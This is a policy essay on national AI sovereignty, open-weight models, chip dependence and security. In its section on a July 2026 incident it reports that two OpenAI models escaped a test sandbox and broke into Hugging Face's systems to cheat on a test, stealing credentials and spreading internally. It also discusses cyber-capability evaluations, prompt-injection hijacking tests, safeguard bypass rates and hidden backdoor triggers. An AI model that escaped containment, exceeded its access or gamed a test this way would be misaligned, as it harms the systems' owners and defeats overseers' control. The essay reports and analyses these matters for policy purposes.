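Events in 2026 partly supported Delangue's argument. Of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that name a base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. But Meta held back the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, after safety reviews found high chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Consensus Drift reported that Alibaba was also signalling a more closed approach. Meta released weights after all later in the year, which was good news for the countries that rely on Llama, but they had no say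 in either decision.

Developers can also tighten a model's licence while keeping its files public. Kan and colleagues report that the Chinese developer Moonshot requires any company that earns more than $20 million a year from serving models to negotiate a separate agreement for Kimi K3.

Even so, if one developer stops publishing its models, the damage is limited, because a country can adapt a different developer's model next time. A government can afford to do this every year if it has kept its training data and tests. It would be stuck only if every good developer stopped publishing at once, or if those still publishing were all in countries it didn't trust.

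To guard against an end to open releases, somebody reliable has to keep training open models, but not every country has to do so. Smaller countries could share the cost, as European ones do in the OpenEuroLLM project. A few teams do have to stay in practice, because a government can't assemble one within a month of the last open release. This is a good reason for Korea, India and Switzerland to continue, but a weaker one for a country with a handful of specialists, who could join a shared project instead.

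### The chips

A country that trains its own model can still depend on foreign chips. Korea's frontier AI programme is meant to make the country more independent, but the government expects to spend 3.9 trillion of the programme's 4.7 trillion won (83%) on 10,000 processors from Nvidia, an American company, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer.

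One partial exception in Korea is Daum, whose search summaries run on a processor from the Korean company FuriosaAI (정, 2026, *다음 AI 요약, 퓨리오사AI NPU로 돌린다”…'풀스택 소버린 AI' 첫 상용화*). But TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and running a finished model is much easier than training one. Kan and colleagues judge that FuriosaAI and Rebellions, another Korean company, remain behind Nvidia and AMD in software and scale.

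Dependence on chips is less dangerous than dependence on an API, at least in the short run. If Washington stopped exports tomorrow, the processors already in a Korean data centre would keep working, but the country could lose access to a rented model the same day. The chip embargo would hurt over several years, as machines failed and rivals bought faster ones.

No country can end this dependence soon. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a Brookings paper by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), recommends "managed interdependence", which therefore has to cover chips too. Korea is well placed to manage its dependence because Nvidia needs advanced memory from SK Hynix. Most countries make nothing that Nvidia needs, but they can buy some of their processors from AMD and favor models small enough to run on the machines they already own.

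## Whether open models make a country more secure

Delangue argues that the spread of open models makes a country safer, because attackers already have AI and openness lets defenders use it too. Governments have reason to doubt this, mainly because criminals and hostile states can download the same models and because many of the best ones are Chinese. A ministry that gives up an American API may therefore end up relying on China instead.

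### Delangue's claim about unequal capability

Before the July attack on his company, Delangue told Turing Post that good security means empowering more defenders than attackers, making attacks expensive, and repairing systems quickly after a successful attack. He sees the most danger when only a few people have a powerful capability, for example because a strong model leaks or a hostile group gets hold of one.

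One of Delangue's two pieces of evidence was that developers fix open-source software much faster than proprietary software. When someone finds a security hole in an open program, the maintainers publish a repair and users want to install it. But an attacker who has downloaded a useful model has no reason to replace it with a safer version. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for opening the software a country runs on than for opening the models that search that software for holes.

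His other example was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that some people thought was too dangerous to release and that now seems harmless. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so that false alarm is little evidence that it is safe to release models that can break into computers by themselves.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. They got in through the system that processes datasets, stole credentials and spread to other internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that they had tampered with the public models on the site. In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation"* (2026), Delangue counted about 17,000 actions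 in four and a half days. Hugging Face later put the figure at about 17,600 over five days, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

Hugging Face's own AI tools detected the intrusion among the daily security alerts. To work out what the intruders had touched, staff first sent the attack log to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

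The staff turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face says AI did in hours what would usually take days, and that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left its systems. Hugging Face was lucky that Z.ai had released the model, which it did only a month earlier.

Delangue told CBS News that his company could not have defended itself with an API, and that open models are the only way for defenders to protect themselves. The company claims less in its written account, where it advises defenders to prepare before an attack by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models."

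The attack is good evidence for that advice. A health ministry investigating a break-in could be blocked by the same filters, and it might not be allowed to send patients' records to a foreign company anyway. But one case can't show that releasing models widely reduces total harm, because it leaves out every attack that open models make easier elsewhere.

API providers could also solve the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. That would probably have been enough for Hugging Face, an American company that already worked with OpenAI. A foreign government would still need the provider's approval, and after the June order it would have reason to worry about needing the US government's approval too. Foreign governments therefore have a stronger case than American firms for running a model on their own servers.

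Delangue also told CBS News that the attack proves that preventing releases "doesn't really work", since the models that carried it out were unreleased. The attack shows that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. But if OpenAI had published the two models, anyone could have run them against any target. Stricter rules for testing would address the failure more directly than publishing or withholding a model.

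### What attackers can do with released weights

The opposing case starts from the fact that nobody can recall a released model. *Beyond the binary*, by the European think tank CFG, warns that other people can retrain such a model to get round its safeguards. The owner of a closed model can watch for abuse, close an account, or improve a safeguard for every user at once, but Z.ai can do none of this for a copy of its model on someone else's computer.

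The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 shortly before the attack. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Users can also alter the weights to remove the remaining refusals, so CAISI treats its results as a minimum estimate of how easy the model is to misuse. Reuters reported that Delangue told the Security Council his company relied on a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. An attacker would also choose the model because it has fewer restrictions.

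GLM-5.2 is worse at hacking than the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it scored 21.4%. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI judged it about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. But the testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal using Opus 4.8 has to get past filters that a GLM-5.2 user doesn't face, so the practical gap is smaller than the gap in scores.

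Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July, is more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute and the American centre, CAISI, tested it together on a simulated company network, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models finished it in six or seven. The network had no active defenders, and nothing happened if a model set off an alarm. Even so, the testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended organisations on its own once someone had given it a way in.

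The delay between a closed model and an open one of similar ability gives some defenders time to prepare. A bank that can use the best closed model can look for its own weaknesses months before criminals can download one as capable. A hospital in a country without access to that model doesn't get that time, although it later faces the same criminals. Delangue is right that this is unfair and dangerous, but developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving hospitals and governments abroad early access, without giving it to everyone.

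His argument is weakest for biology. An engineer can often repair a server within a day, but a new vaccine takes months at best, so defenders would still be at a disadvantage even if their AI were as good as the attackers'. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

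Specialised tools for biologists are often open too. Experts saw a high potential for misuse in 23% of the best-performing ones, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the British think tank BISI of the report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. Only 3% of 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards. The full report concludes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to IISD, which covers sustainable development policy.

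### Licensing and Delangue's reply

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found modern deep learning, addressed the Security Council at the same meeting as Delangue. He called for governments to license frontier AI as they do medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. Under his proposal, developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy, and would have to monitor and report security incidents (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

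Bengio did not mention open models, but the proposal would be much harder on them than on closed ones. A regulator can ground an aircraft after an accident but can't recall published weights, so the decision to license them would have to be right before publication. An insurer would have to cover misuse by strangers for as long as copies exist. Bengio also wants companies "developing and hosting frontier systems" to prove that their products won't be dangerous. Those companies could include Hugging Face, depending on how a law defined hosting.

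Most models on Hugging Face are far less capable than frontier models, so a ministry's tool for summarising records would probably not need a licence. The hard cases are models like Kimi K3, which governments might want for their own defence. Bengio shares part of Delangue's concern, since he named concentration of power as one of three global threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

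Delangue had already rejected this kind of restriction in his Turing Post interview, saying that APIs and limited releases often "give a fake impression of control and safety". There is official evidence that safeguards often fail. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November 2025, reported that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But a provider has a chance to notice attempts made through its API, unlike attempts on a private copy. The update also put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so holding back a model provides only months of safety, though that is still useful.

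Delangue would rather regulate how people use AI than restrict model weights. In a post that The Next Web quotes, he compared weights to steel, APIs to engines and finished applications to cars: "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars." API providers can monitor their customers, and employment law already covers a hiring tool whichever model it uses. He argued that restricting weights would hurt researchers who adapt models to study rare diseases, start-ups that serve neglected languages, and safety researchers who need the weights to examine a model.

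Regulating applications rather than models works well for companies that obey the law. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool can demand tests, and a regulator can fine the seller. But a criminal who downloads Kimi K3 builds his own application and never submits it for testing. Comparing models to steel and applications to cars also understates how finished a modern model is. A model that can carry out most of a network attack needs much less further work than steel needs to become a car. The Next Web also points out that Delangue's company, Hugging Face, distributes the models he wants governments to leave unregulated.

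### China's lead in open models

*State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, by four of the company's staff (Ghosh, Kaffee and colleagues, 2026), reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the year to March 2026, the largest share of any country. Developers had made more than 113,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. A country can therefore rely on a model originally trained in China without knowing it, if a local supplier has built on Qwen and put its own name on the result.

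The download figure is a rough guide to influence. Automated systems repeatedly download small models, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, and a download doesn't show whether anyone used the model for important work.

In December 2024, Delangue warned on a French podcast that if China became by far the strongest in AI, it could spread "certain cultural aspects that the Western world may not want to see spread", according to ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*. He wanted many countries to have AI, without one or two being much stronger than the rest. The article gives the example of a DeepSeek model that summarised the history of the 1980s but stopped when a user asked about Tiananmen Square.

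By August 2026 Delangue was holding up China as an example to Americans. He told CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models" and that he would not be surprised if they led at the frontier by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Quartz reports that he credited their habit of sharing knowledge and criticised American labs for "building in silos". He still held the worry about values that he had repeated in March, but he now mostly used China's success as a reason for American companies to publish more.

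In tests that summer by CAISI, a US government body, a Chinese model scored close to the best American models in some subjects and well below them in others. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
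| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

The first three tests are public, so developers can prepare for them or train on the questions by accident. PortBench is private, and GLM-5.2 did much worse on it than the American models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In the spring, CAISI had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

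An American agency has an interest in finding that American models lead, but it also published results that favour GLM-5.2. The testers tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an AI agent, and none worked. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks that the testers' software tailored to it, though not as long as the American closed models.

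### What a local copy protects against

As with any open model, a ministry that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers keeps its records at home, provided that its engineers control the outgoing connections. Nobody in China can switch the copy off either. But running the model locally does not change what it learned in training. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on its own servers, so the weak safeguards it found come with every copy. Every copy also carries any political bias the model learned. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese, at about the rate of the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively little in English, Spanish and Arabic. A ministry in Singapore that serves some citizens in Chinese could miss this if it tested the model only in English.

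Hidden flaws are harder to find than censorship. A developer can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and then to write insecure code or give a wrong answer. A buyer who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find the flaw by asking ordinary questions. The American tests of GLM-5.2 covered its abilities, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but not hidden triggers. An American or French model could have one too, but a government has more reason to worry when the developer answers to a state it distrusts. It can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. A program that only summarises documents for a doctor to check can do much less harm than an agent that writes and installs software.

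Delangue thinks openness makes a model's origin less important. When Margaret Brennan of CBS News raised concerns about China, he answered that his team had used "the American version of a Chinese model", which Nvidia had improved. He said American companies can modify open models and run them themselves, which helps make the models safe wherever they come from. His company's disclosure names Z.ai's own GLM-5.2 and does not mention Nvidia. Fortune (2026) and The Next Web also name GLM-5.2. Both accounts can be true if Nvidia altered a copy of GLM-5.2, but Delangue did not say what Nvidia had changed.

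What Nvidia did to the Chinese model matters for Delangue's argument. Companies often compress a model to run it on fewer chips, and the compressed model keeps most of what it learned. CAISI tested a compressed GLM-5.2 and reproduced the scores that Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks. If Nvidia only did something similar, the Chinese model's biases and any hidden flaws probably survived. Further training could have removed some of them, but finding out which would require testing the model before and after, even if it now has an American label.

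Governments would have to repeat such tests often. According to NIST, the American testing centre's parent agency, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, less than a month after the centre published its findings on GLM-5.2. A ministry can keep using the version it has tested, but that version's weaknesses will remain.

The United States could also interfere with the supply. The Next Web reports that American policymakers are considering limits on Chinese open models because of national security concerns. Hugging Face is an American website. A government would be safer if it stored models from several countries and asked each one the same sensitive questions in its citizens' languages. Where the answers differ, its own experts can decide which model to trust.
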